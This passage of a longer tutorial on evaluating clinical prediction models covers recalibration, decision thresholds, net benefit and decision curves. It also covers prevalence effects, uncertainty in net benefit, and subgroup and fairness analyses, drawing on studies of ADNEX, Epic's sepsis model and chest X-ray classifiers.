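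Ebrahim's simulations suggest how many local patients recalibration needs. With 100 patients and about 10 events, logistic recalibration more than doubled one model's calibration error (ICI), from 0.015 to 0.035. With 500 patients, it maintained or slightly improved the calibration of reasonable models and greatly improved that of poor ones. At a 3% event rate, where 500 patients have only about 15 events, it still more than halved the error of a badly overfitted model. Isotonic regression did worst at both sample sizes. When the event rate changed between two real populations, such as from 4.9% to 19% in a sepsis dataset, logistic recalibration on 500 patients cut the ICI from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033. But it worsened the calibration of models built on 3,000 patients from the same population, because the small sample added noise to predictions that were already good.

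The number of events needed to validate a model depends on the model. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* shows that a model with a higher AUC needs fewer events for a precise calibration slope but more for a precise intercept. The choice of updating method depends on the cause of the miscalibration. Updating the intercept suits a model whose only problem is a changed event rate. According to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, this is usually not enough for a model built on a small sample, because such a model is probably overfitted as well. If a predictor has a different effect in the new population, researchers may have to re-estimate the model's coefficients.

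*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises measuring the original model's performance before changing it. The updated model then needs testing on patients whose data were not used to update it. Li and colleagues recalibrated the heart equations on 60% of their cohort and tested them on the other 40%.

### When calibration matters less

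A model that predicts the average risk of 3.8% for every patient is perfectly calibrated at the moderate level, but it is useless because it never helps a doctor treat two patients differently. It flags nobody at a 10% threshold and everybody at a 2% threshold. Calibration is useful only in a model that also separates higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

A miscalibrated model can still lead to good decisions. At a 10% threshold, Models A and B flag the same 100 patients. The heart attack model was wrong mainly at predicted risks above 20%, and Riley and colleagues think it may still be useful because it would inform decisions at thresholds between 5% and 10%. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that moderate calibration is enough to avoid harm on average but is not necessary. At a given threshold, a model beats treating nobody if the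 event rate among flagged patients is above the threshold, and beats treating everybody if the rate among unflagged patients is below it.

Some clinics select patients by rank and never use a threshold. If a nurse can visit 100 patients a month, the clinic takes the 100 with the highest scores, and Models A and B produce the same list. Hoessly's formulas support the view that ranking is enough here, because when two models select the same number of patients, the better one is the one whose selected patients have the higher event rate. The clinic should measure that rate instead of the AUC, which also depends on the order of the 900 people the nurse will not visit. This argument assumes that the ranking is fair across groups, which is false if the model overestimates risk in one group and not in another.

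Someone still has to decide whether 100 visits are worth paying for. If a visit halves a patient's risk, the programme will prevent 10 events a month, but Model B's predictions imply that it will prevent 20. Patients may also be told their predicted risk. *Calibration* gives the example of couples considering in vitro fertilisation, who are given false hope if a model overestimates their chance of a live birth, however well it ranks them against other couples.

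## Choosing a decision threshold and measuring net benefit

Once a model's predicted risks are roughly right, somebody has to choose the decision threshold. The choice depends on how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease and how much it harms a patient who does not. *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls these the profit *P* and the loss *L*. Treating a patient whose risk is *p* is worthwhile on average if

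*p* × *P* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

At the decision threshold *t* the two sides are equal, so

*t* / (1 − *t*) = *L* / *P*

The left side is the odds of the threshold. At 10% the odds are 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, as in the earlier examples. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would have a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk but not below it considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

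### Who sets the threshold

Trial results are sometimes enough to calculate the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of the people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug's benefit equals its harm at a 10% risk of heart attack, because a tenth of 10% is 1%, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. In general, a better treatment has a lower threshold.

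Usually the harms are too different for such a calculation, and clinicians have to judge. Vickers and colleagues suggest starting from the extremes. A doctor would not biopsy a man with a 1% risk of high-grade prostate cancer and would certainly biopsy one with a 99% risk. Moving inwards from both ends, the doctor eventually hesitates. The doctor might decide, for example, that it is worth doing at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer, which means a threshold of 10%.

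Patients also differ, so a father of young children may want a biopsy at a lower risk of cancer than an older man who dislikes invasive procedures. Researchers therefore need a range of reasonable thresholds. For prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues set the upper limit at 20%, because they think nobody could reasonably insist on a higher risk before having one. For a skin biopsy, which is much safer, a threshold of 2% or 3% is plausible. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries arrived at a range of 5% to 40%. A clinician using 5% accepts 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, while a clinician using 40% accepts three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones.

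Many researchers instead choose the threshold that maximises a statistic. *Development and validation of a predictive model for severe radiation-induced esophagitis*, a study of lung cancer patients, used a threshold of about 13%, which maximised the Youden index. As explained earlier, this method ties the threshold to the prevalence, whatever harms the errors cause.

### From the threshold to net benefit

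Vickers and Elkin introduced net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They wanted a measure that took consequences into account but needed no data beyond the patients on whom researchers test the model. The derivation has four steps:

1. Give a value of 1 to treating a patient who has the disease, compared with leaving that patient untreated.
2. By the threshold equation, treating a patient without the disease then does harm of *t*/(1 − *t*).
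3. Add up the values for everyone the model flags: true positives (TP) minus false positives (FP) × *t*/(1 − *t*).
4. Divide by the number of patients, *n*.

Net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Treating no one has a net benefit of 0, and a perfect model has a net benefit equal to the prevalence. Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to net profit, where true positives are income, false positives are expenses in a foreign currency, and the threshold sets the exchange rate. The formula has no term for missed cases, but each one lowers net benefit because it means one fewer true positive.

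The table applies the formula to ADNEX in the 894 women described earlier, 434 of whom had cancer, at a threshold of 10%.

| | Extensive surgery, cancer | Extensive surgery, benign tumour | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive surgery for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extensive surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| ADNEX after recalibration | 427 | 269 | 0.444 |

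For ADNEX, the net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9) = 0.443. Most of this comes from the high prevalence, because operating extensively on every woman would give 0.428. Using ADNEX adds 0.014, equivalent to about 14 more true positives per 1,000 women.

Compared with giving every woman extensive surgery, using ADNEX misses 20 cancers and spares 296 women with benign tumours the operation. At a 10% threshold, sparing nine women counts as much as treating one cancer properly, so sparing 296 counts as much as treating about 33 cancers. Subtracting the 20 missed leaves 13 in 894 women, or 14 per 1,000. This is a net figure and does not mean that surgeons find 14 more cancers.

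When the usual practice is to treat everyone, Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing the gain as interventions avoided. Multiplying the gain of 0.014 by nine gives about 0.13, so ADNEX is as good as a method that spares about 130 women in 1,000 the larger operation without missing any cancer.

Using a model may cost money or cause discomfort. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues suggest choosing the largest number of patients one would put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtracting the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. ADNEX gains one true positive for every 69 women, so it is worth using only if one would put at least 69 women through an equally burdensome perfect test to find one cancer.

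### Why recalibration lowers accuracy but not net benefit

ADNEX's risk estimates were too low for these women, but recalibrating them lowered its accuracy from 0.79 to 0.69. Van Calster and colleagues found that F1 also fell, from 0.82 to 0.76, while net benefit barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.444.

The recalibrated model predicts higher risks, which puts 118 more women over the 10% threshold. Of these, 13 had cancer and 105 did not, so the model makes 92 more errors and its accuracy falls. At a 10% threshold, 105 false alarms are as bad as about 12 missed cancers, so finding 13 more cancers is just worth it. Because 11% of the newly flagged women had cancer, which is very close to the threshold, it hardly matters which operation they have.

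The researchers fitted and scored the correction on the same 894 women, so the tiny gain may be partly due to chance. But a developer relying on accuracy or F1 would have rejected the corrected risks. Net benefit is a proper measure, so on average it would not lead to that choice.

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold, alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. The best strategy at each threshold is the one with the highest net benefit. The table gives three points on the model's curve for the 1,000-patient example, in which 5% of patients have the disease.

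| Threshold | Model | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.029 | −0.056 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.017 | −0.357 | 0 |

The line for treating everyone falls as the threshold rises, because each false positive counts for more, and it crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. The model is the best choice at all three thresholds. Ideally, a model has the highest net benefit across the whole range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable. If it is highest in only part of that range, Vickers and colleagues would normally conclude that its benefit is unproven or limited to people with particular preferences. Tests A and B have the same AUC, but their curves cross at a threshold of 5%.

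Evaluators should choose the threshold by weighing the harm of missed cases against the harm of false positives, before anyone draws the curve. The net benefit of 0.040 at 2% does not make 2% the best threshold, because each row weighs false positives against true positives differently.

At high thresholds, decision curves often shrink towards zero and become hard to tell apart. Hoessly suggests plotting the PPV beside them, using the identity

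Net benefit = share of patients flagged × (PPV − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

For ADNEX this is 0.647 × (0.716 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 0.443 again. The model beats treating no one wherever the PPV is above the threshold. The formula also shows that an error in the risks does more harm when the model flags many patients.

### How a model can be worse than no model

Miscalibration can push net benefit below that of treating everyone or no one. Model B from the calibration section predicts risks twice as high as they should be. At a 30% threshold it flags 100 patients, but only 20 of them fall ill, so its net benefit is 0.020 − 0.080 × 0.43, or −0.014. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero, so the clinic would do better without the model.

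Predicted risks that are too low do harm at low thresholds. Suppose another model halves the risks of the same 1,000 patients, predicting 10% for those whose true risk is 20% and 1% for those whose true risk is 2%. At a 1.5% threshold, it leaves the 900 patients with a true risk of 2% untreated, although their risk is above the threshold. Its net benefit is 0.019, compared with 0.023 for treating everyone.

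*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two models that predict prostate cancer, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. At thresholds of 30% or below, neither model had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man with a raised blood marker, and few men would choose a threshold above 30%. The model with the higher AUC was miscalibrated.

### Common misuses

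*Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* plotted thresholds from 0 to 1, found where the model's curve crossed the lines for treating everyone and treating no one, and called the interval between the crossings the reasonable range of thresholds. This is circular, because any model that beats both lines somewhere will look useful throughout a range defined by where it beats them.

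The oesophagitis study plotted net benefit at thresholds up to 80%. At its 13% threshold the net benefit was 0.03 to 0.04, which the researchers equated with three to four net true positives per 100 patients, "avoiding unnecessary interventions without increasing missed cases". Net benefit cannot support that claim because it does not measure how many cases the model missed. At this threshold, a net benefit of 0.03 could come from finding three cases per 100 patients with no false alarms, or five cases with 13 false alarms.

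They also concluded that the model "yields tangible clinical gain". But a decision curve comes from records of patients whose care the model did not influence. It shows the net benefit that would result if clinicians acted on every flag and the treatment helped as much as the threshold implies. Testing whether those conditions hold takes a different kind of study.

### Expected cost and standardised net benefit

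Expected cost adds up the errors instead of the successes:

Expected cost = missed cases/*n* × cost of a missed case + false alarms/*n* × cost of a false alarm

With a cost of 9 for each false negative and 1 for each false positive, ADNEX at its 10% threshold has an expected cost of (20 × 9 + 164)/894, or 0.385, and the recalibrated version has 0.371. When the costs match the threshold, expected cost and net benefit always rank models in the same order.

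Researchers who use expected cost, however, usually search for the cut-off that minimises it. For ADNEX, the lowest expected cost is 0.355, at a cut-off of 6% on the original risks and 15% on the recalibrated ones. The minimum is the same for both versions because recalibration changed the risks but not the order of the patients. The minimum expected cost measures what a clinic could achieve after finding the best cut-off for its own patients, whereas net benefit measures what happens if clinicians take the predicted risks at face value. A clinic without its own data for finding a cut-off should give more weight to net benefit.

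*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) connects Brier curves with decision curves. A Brier curve plots expected cost with the cut-off fixed at the threshold that the costs imply, and the area under it is the Brier score. At any threshold, the same model does best on both curves. Millard and colleagues also suggest drawing the highest net benefit that recalibration could achieve beside the model's actual curve, so that readers can see how much net benefit the model loses through miscalibration at each threshold.

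Averaging net benefit over thresholds can mislead unless the weights are chosen to suit the case. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* proposes one weighted average. Averaging is difficult because net benefit gives a true positive a value of 1 at every threshold. Suppose one man would have a biopsy at a 5% risk because he is unusually afraid of cancer, and another only at 20%. Net benefit assumes that both would gain equally from having a cancer found and that they differ only in how they feel about biopsies. Brier curves instead hold constant the sum of the harms of a false positive and a false negative, so an average over the same thresholds can favour a different model.

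Standardised net benefit is net benefit divided by prevalence, so a perfect model always scores 1. ADNEX scores 0.912 before recalibration and 0.915 after. Van Calster and colleagues report that data scientists may find this measure convenient for comparing populations, while decision scientists object that a model's usefulness depends partly on prevalence. Operating extensively on everyone scores 0.88, so a model's high score still needs to be compared with that baseline.

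### When staff or beds are limited

The formula assumes that the clinic can treat everyone the model flags. In the 1,000-patient example, the model flags 135 people at a 10% threshold. If the clinic has room for only 44, it should take the 44 with the highest risks, which here are those above 30%. The weight of a false positive should remain one ninth, because a shortage of beds does not make unnecessary treatment more harmful. Net benefit is then (25 − 19/9)/1,000, or 0.023, compared with 0.029 with enough beds. The shortage reduces net benefit by the equivalent of 6 or 7 true positives per 1,000 patients, which a manager can compare with the price of more beds.

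Treating everyone is also no longer possible, so the model has to beat whatever method the clinic now uses to choose its 44 patients.

### When prevalence varies

A decision curve shows net benefit at the prevalence in the test data. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* reported a benefit at thresholds from 10% to 60% in a dataset where 33.8% of patients had sepsis. In emergency departments, 5% to 15% of patients have sepsis, and the researchers acknowledged that the higher prevalence in their data had inflated the net benefit.

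Net benefit can be misleading when prevalence is high. If the model in the 1,000-patient example kept its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity where 30% of patients have the disease, its net benefit at a 10% threshold would rise from 0.029 to 0.232. But treating everyone would have a net benefit of 0.222, so the model's advantage over the best alternative would shrink from 0.029 to 0.010.

In *Applicability Area*, Liu, Wei and Lehmann propose fixing the ratio of harm to benefit and finding the prevalences at which a model beats both treating everyone and treating no one. For the same model and a ratio of one to nine, the range is about 1.4% to 33%. They repeat this at every cut-off and add up the ranges. In a diabetes dataset, the best model by this measure ranked 23rd by AUC. Part of that gap arises because they ranked models scored at different harm ratios together. The same kind of model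 with the same AUC scored 0.252 at one ratio and 0 at another. The measure also counts a tiny advantage the same as a large one and includes prevalences a clinic will never see.

Flores and colleagues instead average over a range of prevalences that the user specifies. Suppose a clinic acts at a 10% risk and expects a prevalence between 2% and 10%, while the prevalence in the test data is 5%.

1. Adjust each patient's risk to each prevalence in the range by multiplying the odds. A patient with an 8% risk in the test data would have a risk of about 3% where the prevalence is 2%, and about 16% where it is 10%.
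2. Apply the threshold. This patient is flagged wherever the prevalence is above about 6.3%. If she has the disease, the model is wrong below that prevalence, and if she does not, it is wrong above it.
3. Weight the errors as net benefit does and average them over the range.

If the prevalences are evenly spaced on the log odds scale, the average becomes a version of the log score, a standard proper measure that penalises the model for each patient by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Unlike the standard log score, this bounded version ignores differences in risk that could not change a decision. In this example, the model would flag everyone with a test-data risk above about 22% at any prevalence in the range, and no one below 5%. Only the risks in between affect the score, so only those need to be well calibrated.

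The log score doesn't depend on a single prevalence, as a decision curve does, or on prevalences set by the model's own scores, as the AUC does. But it assumes that sick patients look the same everywhere, that healthy patients do too, and that only their proportions change. Flores and colleagues exclude models that predict future events, for which this assumption is often false. It can also fail for diagnosis. The model for blocked coronary arteries mentioned earlier overestimated risk in Innsbruck even though the disease was more common there, which a change in prevalence alone cannot explain.

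The score also uses a single ratio of harms, and its average could hide the harm a model does at one end of the range. Its units mean little to clinicians, who can understand "14 true positives per 1,000 women" much more easily. It seems better suited to choosing among candidate models than to persuading a hospital to adopt one.

### Whether net benefit needs a confidence interval

Researchers who test a model on a few hundred patients normally report how much chance could have affected the result, but there is disagreement about whether they should do so for net benefit.

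Vickers and colleagues argued in 2023 that confidence intervals and significance tests for net benefit usually do harm. They give the example of a traveller choosing between two buses to the station. One has arrived in time for the train on 70% of past trips and the other on 67%. The difference is not statistically significant, but the traveller has to take one and should take the first. Similarly, a doctor must either order a biopsy or not.

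Their main example is a hypothetical model for high-grade prostate cancer, tested on 600 men. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.167, compared with 0.157 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to avoiding 9 biopsies per 100 men, but its 95% interval just includes zero. Statistical significance would require four or five times as many men at that threshold and about 12,000 at 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 would probably be too few. They conclude that requiring significance would keep useful models out of clinics. The sample size needed at 5% is less alarming than it looks, because few men in a group where a quarter have the cancer will have a risk below 5%, and a model that seldom changes a decision has little benefit to detect.

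Others want the intervals. Kerr and colleagues, quoted in the 2023 paper, say that policy makers "need some quantification of uncertainty", especially where the current policy is to treat no one. Hoessly also advises showing uncertainty. The bus comparison fits a hospital less well than a doctor, because a hospital can keep its present practice while it collects more data, and the money spent installing a model is hard to recover.

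Both sides agree that uncertainty matters when deciding whether to do more research. For that decision, Vickers and colleagues prefer calculating the probability that the model is the best of the options. A probability near 1 leaves little doubt, while one just above 0.5 means that the model is the best choice for now but needs further study. They also suggest estimating how much patients would gain from better information. That gain is largest when the model could greatly help or greatly harm many people.

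If researchers report an interval, it should be for the difference between two strategies. *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires*, a study of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease, advised caution about its best model because the confidence band around that model's curve overlapped the other curves. Overlap is a poor guide to whether the models differ, because all of them were scored on the same patients, and a sample that happens to include more sick people raises every curve.

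ADNEX appears to have a higher net benefit than operating extensively on everyone, even though the 95% interval for its net benefit, 0.411 to 0.475, includes the 0.428 for that strategy. A rough calculation from the 20 cancers the model missed and the 296 women it spared extensive surgery gives an interval for the difference of 4 to 25 true positives per 1,000 women.

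## Checking performance in subgroups of patients

A model can do well on average and still do poorly on one kind of patient. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease, 900 of them in a common form and 100 in a rare one, and a model finds 95% of the common cases and 40% of the rare ones. It finds 855 + 40 = 895 people, so its sensitivity is 89.5%, but 60 of the 105 people it misses have the rare form. If it missed every rare case, its sensitivity would still be 85.5%.

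### Subgroups that nobody recorded

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for cases where the data do not show which patients belong to the group on which the model performs worse. This happens easily because one label often covers several conditions. For example, "lung cancer" includes tumours that look quite different on a scan.

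Their main example is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung and can collapse it. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on an X-ray. A neural network detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.87, but a radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax images showed one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless. The network had apparently learned to recognise the treatment, much as the first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics to predict sepsis.

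Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98% on 643 fractures. Its sensitivity was 91% for cervical fractures, an uncommon type that made up 13% of the fractures but about 7 of the 12 that the detector missed. The researchers trace such weaknesses to four causes: the subgroup is rare, its visual signs are subtle, its labels are unreliable, or the image contains something that merely accompanies the disease, such as a drain.

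Image datasets also seldom record how strongly the doctor already suspected the disease. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, estimated this prior risk from the discharge summaries of patients' earlier hospital stays. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), the AUC was 0.90 in the quarter of X-rays with the lowest prior risk and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest. When they matched each X-ray that showed a finding with one that did not, from a patient with about the same prior risk, the AUC for pneumothorax fell from 0.88 to 0.72.

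This may mean that the model infers part of the patient's history from the image, which would give the doctor no new information. Alternatively, high-risk patients without the disease may have X-rays that are harder to read. The analysis cannot separate these explanations, and it covers only patients with an earlier hospital stay.

### What subgroup AUCs leave out

Calculating an AUC for each subgroup can be misleading. Tuttle and colleagues broke down the Tufts results for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model by age, counting each hospital stay once and raising an alert at a score of 25.

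| Age | Stays | With sepsis | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 0.87 | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 0.86 | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 0.75 | 67% | 68% | 14% |

The model has its highest AUC in the youngest patients, but at a threshold of 25 it misses 35 of the 54 who developed sepsis. Older patients tend to have higher scores whether or not they have sepsis, so the same threshold flags a larger share of them than of younger patients. An AUC calculated within one age group cannot show this difference in scores between groups.

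The same thing happens with skin cancer. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, tested the winning algorithm from a 2020 melanoma competition on 603 images from a New York cancer centre. Its AUC was 0.85 for patients under 65 and 0.83 for older patients. At the same threshold, its specificity was 54% for the younger patients but 24% for the older ones.

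Calibration can also differ between groups with similar AUCs. On the competition's own 10,982 images, the algorithm's AUC was about 0.95 for both men and women, and nearly the same above and below the age of 50. To check calibration, Dominique and colleagues trained additional models that used age, sex, body site, hospital and image features to predict where the algorithm's risk estimates were wrong. If such models can predict the errors in patients they have not seen, the algorithm must be miscalibrated for some patients. Shuffling one characteristic at a time shows which ones matter. Age mattered most, and sex also contributed.

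Unlike checking a fixed list of groups, this test can find a miscalibrated combination that nobody thought to list. But Dominique and colleagues set the tolerated error to zero, so with thousands of images the test could detect errors too small to matter. It also does not show how far off the risks are at a given age.

Skin tone did not stand out as a cause of miscalibration, but the data included too few images of darker skin to have much chance of showing an effect. The New York images included 22 from patients with type IV skin, on a scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and none from patients with types V or VI. The algorithm's AUC was highest for type IV, at 0.95, but only three of those images showed a melanoma.

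Flores and colleagues found a larger conflict between AUC and calibration in an intensive care score that predicts death in hospital. The score's AUC was noticeably better for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but its predicted risks were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. A hospital that looked only at AUC would conclude that the score worked better for African American patients. Flores and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to generalise from. About 10% of the patients died and about 10% were African American, so African American patients who died made up roughly 1% of the sample.

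### The dispute over underdiagnosis

The best-known subgroup study of medical images is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021). They trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, and on all three together, and measured how often the networks classified ill patients as free of disease. In a collection from Boston, this happened more often to women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It also happened more often to Hispanic women than to white women. The same groups had fewer false alarms. A network that was merely worse at reading their X-rays would have made more errors of both kinds, so the researchers concluded that the networks were selectively classifying under-served patients as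 healthy.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that using a single threshold for all groups would produce this pattern even without underdiagnosis in the data. In one of the collections, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had a clear X-ray, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. The network gives higher scores for "no finding" in groups where clear X-rays are more common, so a single threshold leads to more wrong all-clears and fewer false alarms in those groups.

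They also objected to the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. If radiologists had overlooked disease in some group, the training and test labels would contain the same mistakes. A network would then be scored as correct for repeating those mistakes and as wrong for detecting the missed disease. They argued only that the study could not establish whether the networks were fair.

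Later work supports the point about thresholds. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that recorded race. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between race groups. But the false positive rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, typically by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, typically by 6. Training on racially balanced data did not change the pattern.

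All 117 models were scored on the same patients, so their results are not independent confirmations, and one hospital had only 515 Black patients in its test data. A modest difference in AUC could therefore have gone undetected.

The comparison with doctors is less settled. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. On 666 images, the model matched or beat three radiologists overall, but its rates of missed disease differed more than theirs between men and women, old and young, and Black and white patients. The study applied one threshold to everyone, so some of these gaps may have the same cause as those that Lotfinia and colleagues found. That would change the remedy, though it doesn't help patients whose illness the model misses.

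### Why calibration and error rates conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because, when a disease is more common in one group than in another, it is mathematically impossible for an imperfect model to be calibrated in each group and also have equal error rates in both. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 60% or 10%, those risks are correct in both groups, and doctors act on risks of 30% or more. The group with more disease must have a larger share of patients at 60%, so the model flags a larger share of the sick patients in that group, but also a larger share of the healthy ones.

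| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given a 60% risk (flagged) | 400 | 100 |
| Patients given a 10% risk | 600 | 900 |
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 150 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 5% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |

In both groups, 60% of the patients with a predicted risk of 60% have the disease, but the model flags 80% of the sick patients in group A and only 40% in group B. If a developer changed the model so that group B also had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 23%, it would flag 120 sick patients and 194 healthy ones in that group. Only 38% of the group B patients with a predicted risk of 60% would then have the disease.

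The general rule is Bayes' rule written in odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × sensitivity / false positive rate

If an imperfect model has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in two groups, its positive predictive value must be higher in the group with the higher prevalence. A model with many risk levels could be calibrated in both groups and happen to have equal error rates at one threshold, but it can have equal error rates at every threshold only if prevalence is equal or the model makes no mistakes.

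Prevalence often differs between subgroups. In the data used in *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of white patients had an enlarged heart. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups would have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 64% for Black patients and 51% for white patients.

The conflict also explains an odd result in the underdiagnosis study. Among patients whom the networks labelled healthy, women were less likely than men to be ill, and the young were less likely than the old. The networks therefore did better for women and the young by this measure, although the reverse was true by the other measure.

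### Which criterion should give way

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues prioritize missed disease because they are considering triage, where a patient the software labels healthy waits longer for a doctor. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) considers a different case, in which treatment helps more as risk rises and the clinic can treat everyone who needs it. The most accurate risk estimates for each group then also lead to the best decisions for that group. In the example, raising sensitivity in group B to 80% would mean also flagging 600 patients with a 10% risk, 540 of them healthy, although doctors had decided to act only at a risk of 30% or higher.

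The argument for calibration holds only if the model predicts the right outcome. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used US algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their health spending. Its spending predictions were calibrated within each racial group, but it underestimated how ill Black patients were, because they had less access to care and so less was spent on them. *RISED* argues that predictions should track a patient's need for care, which neither calibration nor equal error rates can guarantee.

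### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Giving each group its own cut-off is the easiest way to narrow a gap between groups, because it requires no retraining. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the cut-off in each group before retraining a model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that each additional trait multiplies the number of cut-offs, and that small groups give unreliable ones. They add that race is partly a social category, and that people may describe their own race differently over time. They also doubt that it is ethical to make the model worse for one group, which is sometimes the only way to equalise both error rates.

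A cut-off means the same risk for every patient only if it applies to a correct estimate of risk. Epic's sepsis score is a raw score, so 25 may mean different risks at different ages. At Tufts, 23% of the flagged patients under 34 had sepsis, compared with 14% of those over 69, which suggests that younger patients are flagged only at a higher risk. A lower cut-off for them might make the risk at which patients are flagged more similar across ages. To check, a hospital would need the sepsis rate among young patients who score just below 25.

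If the predicted risks are already correct, separate thresholds for each group mean that a doctor treats one patient at a 10% risk and leaves another untreated at the same risk because they belong to different groups. That needs its own justification, such as a treatment that is more dangerous for one group.

Some performance gaps between race groups can be narrowed without using patients' race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study that did this by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

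### Whether a gap shows unfairness

Pfohl and colleagues go further and argue that unequal performance is poor evidence of unfairness, because even the best possible model will usually perform differently in groups whose patients differ. In the example, sensitivity is twice as high in group A, but the model's predicted risks are correct for everyone.

They propose comparing each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. To check group B, researchers would weight all 2,000 patients so that those with a 60% risk made up 10% of the total, as in group B. Sensitivity in the reweighted population would be 40%, the same as in group B, so the mix of risks explains the entire gap. If group B's sensitivity had been lower, that would have suggested miscalibration. Researchers can also match the groups on patient characteristics, or on whether patients have the disease, depending on what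 they think causes the difference.

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a bad model can pass this check, such as one that gives everyone in group B the group's average risk of 15%. Their experiments used simulated data and US census records, not patient data.

The method cannot correct biased data either. At Tufts, 3.9% of white patients' stays and 1.9% of Black patients' stays involved sepsis. But Sepsis-3 leaves out cases that no doctor suspected. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in Black patients, part of that difference comes from missed cases, which reweighting the same records would not reveal. So judging whether a gap is acceptable depends partly on knowing how often each group really falls ill, and the model's test data may not show this.

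### Running the check

Researchers can carry out a subgroup check in five steps:

1. Choose the subgroups before seeing any results. Besides age, sex and race, the list should include clinical traits (disease subtype, severity, whether treatment has begun) and technical ones (scanner, hospital). The data must record these traits, as *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out.
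2. State how many patients each subgroup has, and how many of them have the condition.
3. Report sensitivity, specificity and PPV at the threshold the clinic will use, with confidence intervals, alongside the AUC.
4. Check calibration in each subgroup, at least with the observed-to-expected ratio. If the model returns a list of possible diagnoses, check how often the list includes the right one.
5. Compare groups within each hospital before pooling the data. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, all 552 Hispanic test patients came from one hospital and most Asian patients from the other, so a pooled difference between groups could really be a difference between hospitals.

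Checking only one or two traits risks missing large gaps in performance. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports on models that detect retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The share of cases they missed differed by 43 percentage points between people aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by only 3 points between men and women.

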